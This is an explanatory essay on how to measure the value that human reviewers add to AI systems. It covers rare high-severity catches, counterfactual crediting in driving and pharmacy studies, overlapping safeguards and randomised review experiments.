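# Measuring the incremental value of human oversight when its benefit is concentrated in rare cases

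## Why can a small average difference hide most of the value of human oversight?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means having a person check the system's outputs and correct or stop it where that seems necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines it as work that people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task to an adequate level. For example, a physician might review the prescriptions that software proposes to renew, or a planner might review a model's sales forecasts. Their time costs money, so employers and regulators want to know what difference they make. The usual measure is the difference in average accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs with the person minus the share without. This difference can be close to zero even when the person prevents or causes enormous losses, because it counts every error equally,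 however large the loss.

The *baseline* is what would have happened without the human reviewer; usually the AI system's output would have gone out unreviewed. An *intervention*, or override, is when the reviewer changes, blocks or replaces that output. An intervention is a *catch* if it prevents or reduces a real error, and a *harmful override* if it makes the result worse than the baseline. Some interventions make no difference. *Severity* is the size of the loss an error causes if nobody corrects it.

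The *per-case difference* is the loss under the baseline minus the loss with the person. It is positive for a catch and negative for a harmful override. The *incremental value* of oversight is the mean of these differences over all cases, or their sum when the total matters. This excludes the cost of the review, which is subtracted to get the net value. Each case happens only once, so one of the two losses is always a *counterfactual*, but we assume for now that both are known.

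### What the person adds, and two other questions

The incremental value of human oversight is how much better a person and an AI system perform together than the AI system performs alone. People often confuse this with whether a person alone beats the AI system, or whether the pair beats both the person alone and the AI system alone. Researchers call this last result *synergy* or *complementarity*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formally separates these comparisons and uses the term "AI augmentation" for cases where the pair beats the AI system alone.

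Clinical data show that an AI system can improve clinicians' accuracy even when the clinicians don't improve the AI system's. In one study, clinicians judged 30 cases of possible inflammation in the small bowel, first unaided and then after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. By the study's counts, the clinicians were right 77.7% of the time unaided, the AI system 80.8%, and the final decisions 80.3%. The final decisions were therefore more than 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the unaided clinicians, but about half a point less accurate than the AI system alone. In another study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. They scored 76.9% alone, the tool scored 72.9%, and the final decisions reached 80.2%, so the endoscopists added more than seven points to the tool's accuracy.

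Most experiments do not measure what the person adds to the AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effect sizes had a corresponding measurement of the AI system alone. In that subset, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This shortfall does not show whether oversight helps, because a pair can do worse than a strong human alone and still outperform a weak AI system. An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by the same researchers is more relevant. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises it as finding that human involvement frequently reduced performance where the AI was already superior.

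A yes-or-no test of synergy also leaves out the size of the difference. In the standard version that *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes, a human-AI pair passes if its loss is strictly lower than both the human's alone and the AI's alone, whether by a cent or by a million dollars.

A person can be much worse than the AI system on average and still be useful. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer might predict less accurately than the formula on every ordinary evening. Researchers still use "broken leg" for cases in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's error.

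Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put numbers on a related possibility. They define the marginal value of a source of information as the reduction in expected loss that it makes possible for someone who already has the other source and uses both optimally. Their paper is about adding an AI system to a doctor. With the roles exchanged, the value of the doctor's information H, given the AI system's information A, is

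v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

where v(A, H) is the value of having both and v(A) the value of the AI system's information by itself.

Suppose that a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and that a doctor and an AI system each independently flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability above one half, neither has any value alone because neither can trigger treatment, but using both is worth a good deal.

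The formula gives a marginal value near zero when the doctor and the AI system read the same X-ray and see the same things in it. This value is also an upper limit, because a real reviewer may combine the two sources of information badly. Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for this, which can exceed the marginal value and make the total negative.

### From the cases changed to the average

Suppose that there are n cases and that the reviewer changes k of them. In the other n − k cases the output goes out exactly as it would have done anyway, so the per-case difference is zero. Only the k changed cases contribute to the sum. Dividing that sum by n is the same as dividing it by k and multiplying by k/n, which gives

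incremental value = share of cases changed × mean per-case difference among changed cases

Companies that run online experiments use the same identity when a new feature reaches only a few of their users. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes how to estimate the effect among the affected users and then multiply it by their share of all users. This assumes that the feature has no effect on anyone else. For oversight, the corresponding assumption is that an unchanged output has the same consequences whether or not a person looked at it. That fails if, for example, review delays every output and the delay does damage.

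The mean among changed cases mixes successes with failures, so it helps to split it:

incremental value = (catches as a share of all cases × mean loss avoided per catch) − (harmful overrides as a share of all cases × mean loss added per harmful override)

The clinical studies show that how often people intervene is a poor guide to whether they should, which is why the split between catches and harmful changes matters. In the small-bowel study, the final decision differed from the AI system's in 699 of 4,480 cases (15.6%); 339 of these changes were catches and 360 were harmful. In the colorectal study, the rate of change was almost the same, 15.3%, but 1,199 changes were catches and 424 were harmful. If every error counts as a loss of one, the changes produced a net loss of 21 in the small-bowel study and a net gain of 775 in the colorectal study.

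Campagner and colleagues also prove a result about when overrides improve accuracy. If the AI system is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows them when they agree, then the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong. But accuracy weights all errors equally. When errors vary in severity, a reviewer whose overrides are mostly wrong can still be worth keeping if the few correct ones prevent severe errors, and one whose overrides are mostly right can do serious harm if the few wrong ones cause them.

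### A worked example

An AI system issues 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer reads all of them at a cost of $5 each. The reviewer changes 200. Of these changes 120 are catches, 60 have no effect and 20 are harmful overrides. An ordinary error costs $100, but two of the errors that the reviewer caught would have cost $250,000 each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cases | Number | Per-case difference | Total |
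|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output unchanged | 9,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Changed without effect | 60 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary catches | 118 | +$100 | +$11,800 |
| Large catches | 2 | +$250,000 | +$500,000 |
| Harmful overrides | 20 | −$100 | −$2,000 |
| All cases | 10,000 | +$50.98 on average | +$509,800 |

Accuracy rises by 120 − 20 = 100 correct outputs in 10,000, or one percentage point. The gross value is $509,800, or $50.98 per output. In the decomposition, the per-output value is the 2% of cases the reviewer changes multiplied by the mean difference of $2,549 among those cases. Catches add $51.18 per output, and harmful overrides subtract $0.20.

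Two cases supply about 98% of the gross value, a share called the *concentration* of the value. Review costs $50,000, so the net value is +$459,800. Without the two large catches, the net value would be −$40,200, because the reviewer saves only $9,800 on the other 9,998 outputs.

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) examines the general problem of why accuracy is a poor guide to financial payoff. It begins with a trader who believes the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. The belief and the bet are consistent because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large.

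Taleb then calculates the error from counting the losses above a high threshold and treating each one as equal to the threshold. For thin-tailed quantities, such as those that follow a normal distribution, this approximation becomes accurate as the threshold rises. For a power law with exponent α greater than 1, the true expected loss remains larger than the estimate by a factor of α/(α − 1), however high the threshold. That factor is 2 when α is 2, and about 7.7 when α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration. Quantities like this, in which rare extreme values contribute much of the mean or variance, are called *heavy-tailed*. Whether a particular AI system's errors cause heavy-tailed losses is an empirical question.

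Suppose an auditor can follow up only 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, drawn at random. The chance that this sample contains neither of the large catches is 0.9 × 0.8999, or about 81%. If the 1,000 outputs instead come from a continuing stream with the same rate of large catches, 2 in 10,000, the chance of finding none is about 82%. An auditor who misses both will estimate the incremental value at roughly $1 per output and reasonably recommend ending a review that costs $5. An auditor who draws one of them will estimate it at about $251, nearly five times the true value.

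The same one-point rise in accuracy can also accompany a net loss. Among the same 200 changes, all 120 catches could be ordinary ones, while two of the 20 harmful overrides cost $250,000 each because the reviewer replaced a correct output with a disastrous one. The gross value would then be $12,000 − $1,800 − $500,000 = −$489,800, and the net value would be −$539,800. An auditor whose sample misses both disasters will again estimate about $1 per output. If there are no large cases, and every catch and every harmful override is worth $100, accuracy still rises by one percentage point, but the review loses $40,000 net.

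### Two mistakes

A difference of one percentage point, or a very high rate of agreement between reviewer and AI system, is not enough to infer that the reviewer is redundant. A pilot scheme in Utah, in which an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, comes close to relying on that inference. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a state spokesperson cited company data in which the agent's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended during the pilot's first five months. Neither percentage measures how much harm would have resulted from following the agent's recommendations when doctors disagreed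 with them.

Fortune (2026) reports that in Utah's pilot, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the agent may handle that category alone. An error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals, like the large ones in the example, would not appear in those 250 about 95% of the time. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes further safeguards, including a retrospective review of another 1,000 patients. Renewals of drugs that patients already take may also contain few severe errors, but that claim needs evidence about how severe the errors are.

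The opposite mistake is to defend oversight by citing disasters it might prevent, when nobody has measured whether it prevents any. Because large catches are rare, a year without one doesn't show that oversight is useless, but the year would look the same with a reviewer who could never make one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises such policies for resting on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

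Rare cases can count against the review as well as for it, because a reviewer with the authority to stop a $250,000 error often has the authority to cause one. In the worked example, the review's benefit in ordinary cases falls about $4 per output short of its cost. Catching one $250,000 error in about every 62,000 outputs would close that gap. Someone who defends the review on these grounds has to show that errors of that size occur at least that often, that the reviewer notices them, and that costly harmful overrides do not cancel the gain.

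## How can one human intervention be credited with a result?

When a reviewer stops a payment, corrects a prescription or takes over the wheel, nobody sees the loss that the AI system's output would have caused. The value credited to the intervention therefore depends on how the evaluator estimates that loss.

People easily confuse the harm an error would have done in a particular case with the harm such errors usually do. Suppose a pharmacist halves an excessive dose, and a blood test the next morning shows that the patient's kidneys were failing. The usual harm from such an overdose is unchanged, but this overdose would clearly have done more harm than usual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in software that generates video of how a drive might have gone. In its example, a car emerges from a side street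 during a recorded drive, and someone asks what the camera would have filmed if the recording vehicle had accelerated. Given the footage from before the change and the new trajectory, the software produces a plausible video in which the other car never appears. A proper answer first uses what happened later to infer the state of the world in that episode, then changes the action and works out the consequences. The researchers could check such an answer only in a simulator, where they ran the same world twice.

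The usual harm is often good enough for estimating a reviewer's total value over thousands of similar cases, because overestimates in some cases offset underestimates in others. When two cases supply 98% of the value, as in the worked example above, these errors don't offset each other, and the reviewer's estimated value depends on what would have happened in those two cases without the intervention.

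### Running the baseline in shadow

The easiest method is to record the AI system's output before a reviewer edits it, and to score both versions once the result is known. This works very well for forecasts of events that the forecast cannot influence, because the reviewer's effect on the forecast error can be calculated rather than estimated. If a model gives a 90% chance of rain, a forecaster lowers it to 60% and the day stays dry, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.36, a reduction of 0.45.

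The method assumes that the result would have been the same whichever version went out, which fails once somebody acts on the output. If a reviewer blocks a payment that the AI system would have approved, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent, whereas the bank does find out if the reviewer releases a payment that the system would have blocked. A shadow record can therefore be complete for one kind of override and nearly empty for the other. The record also becomes less reliable over a series of steps, because after the first change the AI system is responding to a situation it would not have reached by itself.

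Many companies retrain their models on reviewers' corrections, so the output recorded before this month's review may already reflect earlier corrections. Comparing reviewed output with that baseline is the right way to measure what review adds this month, but it understates what review has added since it began.

### Simulating what would have followed

Developers of autonomous vehicles face this problem when a safety driver takes over from the software. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe how their employer, the self-driving company Waymo, handles it. Engineers restart the driving software from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and feed it the recorded sensor data. They use the version the car was running at the time, since later versions had already learned from the takeovers. They compare the simulated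 path with the recorded paths of other road users and count no contact unless the paths overlap. If they do, the engineers replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and check again. For any contact that remains, they estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat. For more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact. In 29 cases it produced a contact that the operator had prevented or made milder. Five of these would probably have set off an airbag, and none reached the two highest of the four severity classes. Almost every takeover therefore had a per-case difference of about zero in collisions, and a small number accounted for all the collisions avoided. Schwall and colleagues add that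 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about the frequency of severe collisions, which are the ones an operator would add the most value by preventing.

A simulation of what would have happened without the intervention is weakest in its assumptions about other people's behaviour. In one simulated collision, a car coming the wrong way down the lane at night hits the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 miles per hour. The engineers took the other driver to be impaired or exhausted and assumed the car would have carried straight on. If the driver would have swerved in time, the operator's takeover did not prevent a collision. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that understanding such reactions is critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*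 (2019) cites earlier work in which the driver model had a large effect on the estimated benefit of driver-assistance systems.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have prevented a real collision. The order of the two checks makes the second error harder to find. They apply the model of human reactions only when the recorded paths overlap, so it can remove a contact but never add one. If an operator's swerve made another driver stop, the first check keeps that driver stopped, and the simulation may not show the collision that the swerve prevented.

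Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, so the company can now observe directly how often they crash with nobody at the wheel. This gives an average baseline crash rate, though for later software and more cities than in 2019. The average cannot show what would have happened in one particular case in 2019 if the human had not taken over.

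### Expert estimates of the harm avoided

A patient's response to a wrong drug is harder to simulate than a car's braking, so studies of hospital pharmacists usually rely on judgement. They multiply two estimates:

expected loss avoided = probability of harm without the intervention × severity of that harm

*Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) estimates the value of 4,257 interventions that pharmacists in Cork recorded during 2012. The lead author rated each one afterwards, setting the probability that it had prevented an adverse drug event at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. The team multiplied each probability by €1,057, an estimate of what such an event costs a hospital. The ratings add up to about 670 events avoided, worth €708,221. The pharmacists' time cost €81,942, so the hospital avoided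 €8.64 of cost for every euro spent.

That ratio depends on numbers nobody observed. About two-thirds of the total benefit comes from 1,101 interventions rated 0.4, and rating them 0.2 would reduce the total by a third. The total also includes every intervention, although physicians recorded an acceptance for only 30% and rejected 61 outright. Counting only the recorded acceptances lowers the ratio to 2.59, while using the highest published cost of an adverse event raises it to 47.28. A similar study from Qatar, *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions*, excludes interventions that physicians did not approve, which is the better choice because a rejected recommendation has no effect.

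When the value lies in rare cases, the scale itself is a bigger problem. With a top probability of 0.6 and one flat cost, no intervention can be worth more than €634. A pharmacist who stops a fatal overdose gets the same credit as one who prevents a treatable rash, if the rater judges the two harms equally likely. The lowest score is zero, so a harmful intervention cannot reduce the total. A study that scores interventions this way would miss both the large benefits of some interventions and the large harms of some overrides, however many cases it included.

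Raters can do better by judging the severity of each case. Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, followed a French hospital for a year. Staff found 449 chemotherapy errors in that time and intercepted 436 before they reached a patient. Pharmacists set aside the prescriptions whose errors would have had no effect, and two physicians independently judged the rest. They concluded that 81.4% of the intercepted prescriptions would have done no harm, 2.6% would have put the patient's life at risk, and between four and eight prescriptions would have killed the patient. One of these was for 592.5 mg of vinblastine instead of 9.48 mg.

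Few people would dispute the severity of that error, but the probability of harm is usually much harder to agree on. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two expert teams agreed almost perfectly on how severe an event was (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but hardly at all on whether the drug had caused it (0.19). Berger, van der Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, asked 79 German hospital pharmacists to rate interventions for their clinical, economic and organisational worth. The pharmacists agreed poorly on all three, and those with at least ten years' experience agreed even less. When they repeated the ratings two weeks later, they were fairly consistent with their own earlier answers, so a study with a single rater can look more reliable than it is.

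Raters may also share a bias. Three of the four panelists in *Clinical pharmacists’ interventions for preventing adverse events in critically ill neonates* were clinical pharmacists, the profession whose benefit the panel was estimating.

Errors that nobody caught offer a partial check on ratings of harm. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, had panels look for actual harm from 368 potentially harmful prescribing errors at a children's hospital. The panels found evidence of harm from 40 of them, or 11%. In Cork, the ratings imply that about 20% of the interventions that addressed a possible adverse event prevented a real one. The hospitals are too different for the gap to prove that the Cork ratings were too high, but without such a figure, raters have little to help them correct a wrong guess. Ranchon and colleagues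 also report that the 13 chemotherapy errors that reached patients caused no damage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each error had an 18.6% chance of doing harm, the share among the intercepted prescriptions, all 13 would be harmless about 7% of the time.

### Overlapping safeguards

The probability of harm also depends on who else might have noticed, so catching an error is worth less if somebody further along would have caught it anyway. In the French hospital, physicians, pharmacists and nurses all intercepted errors. Ward staff stopped one of the potentially fatal ones, an injection of vincristine into the spinal fluid instead of a vein, just in time.

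Suppose that a human reviewer catches 80% of an AI system's errors, an automatic check catches 70%, and the two miss errors independently. Both miss the same 6% of errors (0.2 × 0.3), so together they catch 94%. Adding the human to the automatic check raises the catch rate from 70% to 94%, so the human contributes 24 percentage points. If the check is added to the human instead, the human contributes 80 points and the check 14.

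The *Shapley value* divides credit when contributions depend on order like this. It is a safeguard's average contribution over every order in which the safeguards could be added. For the human it is (80 + 24) / 2 = 52 points, and for the check it is (70 + 14) / 2 = 42. These add up to the safeguards' combined contribution of 94, which makes the Shapley value useful for dividing a budget or a bonus.

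It does not measure what would happen if the human left. The catch rate would fall by 24 points, because the automatic check would stay in place. The drop would be the same if the human worked first. The human would then log 80 catches per 100 errors, but the check would have caught 56 of those anyway. Savings need the same correction. The two large catches in the worked example saved $500,000, but with an independent 70% check downstream, their expected value would be $150,000.

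The manager also can't add up the losses from removing each safeguard separately. Removing the human loses 24 points and removing the check loses 14, but removing both loses 94. If two managers each cut one safeguard because its own figure was small, together they could lose nearly everything.

It is rarely safe to assume that the two safeguards are independent, because errors that are hard for one to detect are often hard for the other too. In the next table, the catch rates stay at 80% and 70%, and only the number of errors that both miss changes.

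| Errors both miss | Errors caught together | Lost if the human leaves | Human's Shapley value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 30 points | 55 points |
| 6% (independent) | 94% | 24 points | 52 points |
| 12% | 88% | 18 points | 49 points |
| 20% | 80% | 10 points | 45 points |

The loss from removing the human varies by a factor of three, while the Shapley value barely changes. Neither catch rate is enough to tell which row applies. Finding out requires running both safeguards on the same errors and counting those that only the human catches, weighted by severity. A reviewer who duplicates the check on every ordinary error may still be the only one who notices a tenfold overdose. But the overlap can also be greatest on such severe errors, and then the reviewer's long record of ordinary catches is not evidence of what they add on the rare ones.

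### Corrections that later reviewers leave standing

When nobody can observe harm, a company can check whether its own staff later undo a correction. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, use this measure on an accounting system in which an AI model categorises transactions and bookkeepers confirm or correct the result. A correction "survives" if no other reviewer overturns it. Sinha and Pandey both work for Docyt, the system's vendor. Their data cover six months, 483 reviewers and 541,621 review events, and reviewers confirmed the model's prediction in 71% of those events.

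Sinha and Pandey argue that a reviewer's value depends on correcting the model when, and only when, it is wrong. They tested whether behaviour alone could identify such reviewers. They scored each pairing of a reviewer with a client business on decision time, consistency and how seldom the reviewer revised earlier decisions. They then split the pairings with few self-revisions by whether at least 85% of the reviewer's corrections survived, meaning that colleagues did not reverse them. Survival averaged 99.2% in the high-survival group and 5.2% in the other, but the low-survival group had the higher behavioural score, 76.2 against 70.1. An employer who rewarded quick, steady, decisive reviewers would therefore have favoured those whose corrections were nearly always reversed.

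The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is less striking than it looks, because survival itself was used to form the groups. Survival across the whole system was about 98%, which suggests that the second group made few of the corrections. The comparison does support the narrower point that the behavioural score could not separate the groups in the right direction.

Whether a correction survives is a proxy for whether it was right. A wrong correction can survive because nobody looks at it again or because the next reviewer makes the same mistake, and a colleague can wrongly reverse a right one. The measure also leaves out errors that a reviewer confirmed, and it gives misfiling an item about a lunch the same weight as misfiling one about an acquisition. One advantage over the pharmacists' scale is that it counts a reviewer's bad corrections against them.

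Sinha and Pandey also tried to estimate each reviewer's causal contribution with Shapley values for a sample of 120 pairings. The values had no relation to survival or any other measure of quality, and correlated only weakly with the number of transactions the reviewer had labelled (r = 0.24). Sinha and Pandey attribute this to the way the system learns, which is close to taking a majority vote of reviewers on each recurring type of transaction, so removing one reviewer seldom changes the result.

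This is the overlap problem again, with many reviewers instead of two safeguards. But these Shapley values measure what a reviewer contributes to training the model, not what a correction is worth to the client whose accounts it fixes. A reviewer whose vote never changes the model may still have stopped a very expensive mistake in one client's books. Sinha and Pandey expect individual value to become measurable in systems where a single judgement decides the outcome.

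They also trained a second model to predict which outputs reviewers would confirm, and simulated sending people only the 20% least likely to be confirmed. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of those. The other 80% contained 29.1% of all corrections, compared with 36.3% when the original model's confidence determined which outputs to send. Whether missing those corrections is acceptable depends on how severe the errors are, which survival does not measure.

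### Hindsight and unrecorded effects

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator who knows which output caused an accident will find the error obvious and too readily conclude that a reviewer would have caught it. When a reviewer has intervened and no accident followed, the rater still knows that a professional objected and has usually read the reasons, so harm seems more likely than if the same output had been one of several hundred that nobody questioned. Both mistakes inflate the apparent value of review. Raters can limit them by judging a mix of changed and unchanged outputs without knowing which are which.

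People are also more likely to remember and record successful catches than harmful interventions. A reviewer who stops a tenfold overdose files a report and remembers the case for years. A loan officer who overrules the software and refuses a good borrower never sees the repayments the borrower would have made, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Studies find harmful interventions when raters have a way to record them. In *Drug-therapy-related problems and pharmacist interventions in the medical ward in northeast Ethiopia*, raters judged that 7 of 143 interventions (4.9%) had negative clinical consequences, and could not determine the effect of another 35. But the study's scale, the same CLEO tool that the German pharmacists used, runs from −1 for any negative effect to 4 for a prevented death, so an intervention that killed a patient would score the same as one that caused a mild headache.

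Some effects of review occur before any intervention. People who expect a colleague to check their work may take more care, so some errors never reach the reviewer, or they may take less care because they trust the reviewer to catch mistakes. Either way, review changes outcomes in cases with no logged intervention, so the rule that outputs the reviewer leaves unchanged contribute zero no longer holds.

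*Medication audit and feedback by a clinical pharmacist decrease medication errors* illustrates the difficulty of crediting a result to one intervention. After a pharmacist began auditing prescriptions in a children's intensive care unit and giving the staff feedback, recorded errors fell from 153 in the period before to 90 in the period after, although the pharmacist audited only a third of the patients. Part of the fall could be due to the pharmacist's direct corrections, what doctors learned from the feedback, or greater care with the patients who weren't audited. Harmful errors fell from 23 to 6, but the time-series analysis found no statistically significant change in them.

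None of the methods for crediting a single intervention can detect an effect of review that occurs without an intervention, because each method starts from one. Measuring such an effect requires comparing whole teams or periods with and without review, preferably with review assigned at random.

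## Which experiments measure the effect of human review?

To measure what a reviewer adds, an experimenter needs to compare results with and without the reviewer on otherwise similar cases. The closest comparison is to score the same case twice, once with the AI system's output and once with the reviewed output. This works when the experimenter can find out how both versions would have turned out. When the output changes what happens next, the experimenter has to release some outputs unreviewed and should choose them at random. The experimenter can randomize once per case or, if an AI system works through a long task, at every step.

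### Scoring both versions of every case

In the worked example above, the reviewer made 120 catches and 20 harmful overrides in 10,000 cases. In the other 9,860 cases the two versions are either both right or both wrong, so they cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the 140 cases in which exactly one version is right. If review made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be a catch as a harmful override, like the toss of a coin. With b catches and c harmful overrides, the test statistic is

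z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Values of z beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. In the worked example, z is 100/√140, or about 8.5. It is −0.8 for the small-bowel study, which had 339 catches and 360 harmful changes, and 19 for the colorectal study. Both studies' values are too far from zero because the test assumes that decisions are independent. The 4,480 small-bowel decisions concerned only 30 patients' cases, so one unusual case could push about 150 decisions in the same direction.

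Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases an experiment needs. Suppose the AI system in the worked example is wrong 5% of the time and review lowers this to 4%. Comparing 10,000 reviewed outputs with 10,000 different unreviewed ones adds noise from chance differences between the two sets of cases, and the standard error of the difference is 0.29 percentage points. Scoring the same 10,000 outputs with and without review lowers it to 0.12. Separate groups would each need about six times as many cases to be as precise.

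McNemar's test still treats all errors as equal. To include severity, the analyst can use the per-case differences, d:

z = Σd / √Σd²

If every d is 1, 0 or −1, this reduces to McNemar's formula. With the dollar amounts from the worked example, z falls from 8.5 to 1.4, because two catches account for nearly all of both sums. The same record is therefore overwhelming evidence that the reviewer improves accuracy but weak evidence that the reviewer saves money. The 1.4 is itself unreliable because so few cases carry the value. In the version where two harmful overrides cost $250,000 each, McNemar's z is still 8.5, although the reviewer loses about half a million dollars.

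### Assigning review at random

When a paired record is incomplete, as with blocked payments, the experimenter can randomly assign each case to review or no review and compare the average losses. This comparison includes harm that a paired record misses, such as damage from delays caused by review.

An experiment that randomly assigns individual cases to review may miss the effect of expecting a check. Staff who know that half of their cases will go to a reviewer, but not which half, may take the same extra care over all of them. Randomly assigning whole teams to have their cases reviewed or not avoids this problem, but an experiment with 20 teams has only 20 independent units, no matter how many cases the teams handle.

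Random assignment also dilutes the effect of review. If the reviewer changes 2% of outputs, the other 98% add noise and almost no information. Splitting the worked example's 10,000 cases into two groups of 5,000 gives the one-point gain in accuracy an expected z of only 2.4.

Companies that run online experiments reduce this noise with *triggered analysis*, described in *Zero to Hero*. They analyze only the users whom the new feature could have affected, then scale the result to all users. For review, the relevant cases are those in which the reviewer would change the output, but nobody knows which these are in the unreviewed group. Comparing the changed cases in the reviewed group with all the cases in the unreviewed group would be misleading, because reviewers mostly change outputs that look wrong.

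One solution is to have the reviewer read every output, then use a random draw to determine whether each requested change takes effect. In the worked example, about 100 of the 200 requested changes would go through. If the 60 changes that don't affect correctness were to outputs that were right either way, about 60% of the outputs would be wrong in the group that kept the AI system's version and 10% in the group that got the reviewer's changes. Multiplying this 50-point difference by the 2% of cases that the reviewer wants to change gives the same one-point gain as before, but with a z of about 8.7. The reviewer must not know the result of the draw in advance, or they may pay less attention to cases where their opinion will not count.

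Achieving this precision raises an ethical problem, because half of the errors the reviewer has flagged still go ahead. The design also measures only the effect of the reviewer's changes, not the effect of any extra care people take because they expect their work to be checked.

Many experiments randomise the AI system's advice but have a human make every decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. Its model splits the expected result into two parts: the result if every recommendation took effect directly, and the gain or loss from people departing from the recommendations, which is the incremental value of the human.

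The participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own judgement than with ones optimised directly for hiring. The best design assumed that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone. The experiment is evidence that people can add something to an algorithm, at least on a simulated task. It also means that a reviewer's measured value is specific to that person and system, so a company that replaces its AI system should measure it again.

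### Randomising review within a task

An AI agent handling a customer's request may make a series of *tool calls*, which are instructions to other software, for example to look up an account or cancel an order. Assigning whole tasks to review shows whether reviewing every call helps, but not which calls are worth a reviewer's time. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomises whether each call is reviewed. The reviewer is another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, so the results don't estimate what a person adds, but the same design would work with a human reviewer.

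Before an agent's call takes effect, the software records the call and everything that has happened so far in the task, which together form the history H. It then randomly either sends the call to the reviewer (A = 1) or lets it through without review (A = 0). It repeats this for each call until the task ends with an outcome Y, such as success or failure. Health researchers know this kind of design as a micro-randomised trial.

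The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens to the later ones. Sawarni and colleagues define three effects:

- The *blip with randomised continuation* is the effect of reviewing one call when random draws still decide which later calls are reviewed.
- The *blip with no-treatment continuation* is the effect of reviewing one call when nobody reviews any later call.
- The *policy gain* is the effect of reviewing every call of a chosen kind throughout the task, compared with never reviewing.

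In symbols, a blip is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

where Y(1; π) is the outcome if the current call is reviewed, Y(0; π) is the outcome if it is not, and π is the rule for later calls. Sawarni and colleagues average this over all calls in a group G, such as order cancellations. The policy gain is

Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀)

where V is the expected outcome, π_G reviews every call in G and no others, and π₀ reviews nothing. The policy gain is the closest to incremental value, because its baseline is the AI system working alone from start to finish.

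The three effects can differ widely. Suppose an agent makes an error that a reviewer could notice at either of two later calls, with an independent 80% chance each time. Reviewing the first call raises the chance of catching the error by 80 points if no review follows. It adds only 48 points if the second call has an even chance of review, because the second review would sometimes have caught the error anyway. Reviewing both calls catches the error 96% of the time, so adding the two separate 80-point effects would overstate the gain from a policy of reviewing both.

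For the blip with randomised continuation, Sawarni and colleagues use an *augmented inverse-probability-weighted* (AIPW) estimator. It gives each call a score:

D = m(H, 1) − m(H, 0) + [A / e(H)] × [Y − m(H, 1)] − [(1 − A) / (1 − e(H))] × [Y − m(H, 0)]

Here m(H, 1) and m(H, 0) are a statistical model's predictions of the outcome with and without review, and e(H) is the probability that the call went to review. The estimated effect for a group is the average of D over its calls.

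The first two terms are the effect the model predicts. The other two correct the model's errors using the observed outcome. Dividing by the assignment probability compensates for the calls that received the opposite assignment. In these experiments e(H) was always one half, so each observed error is doubled.

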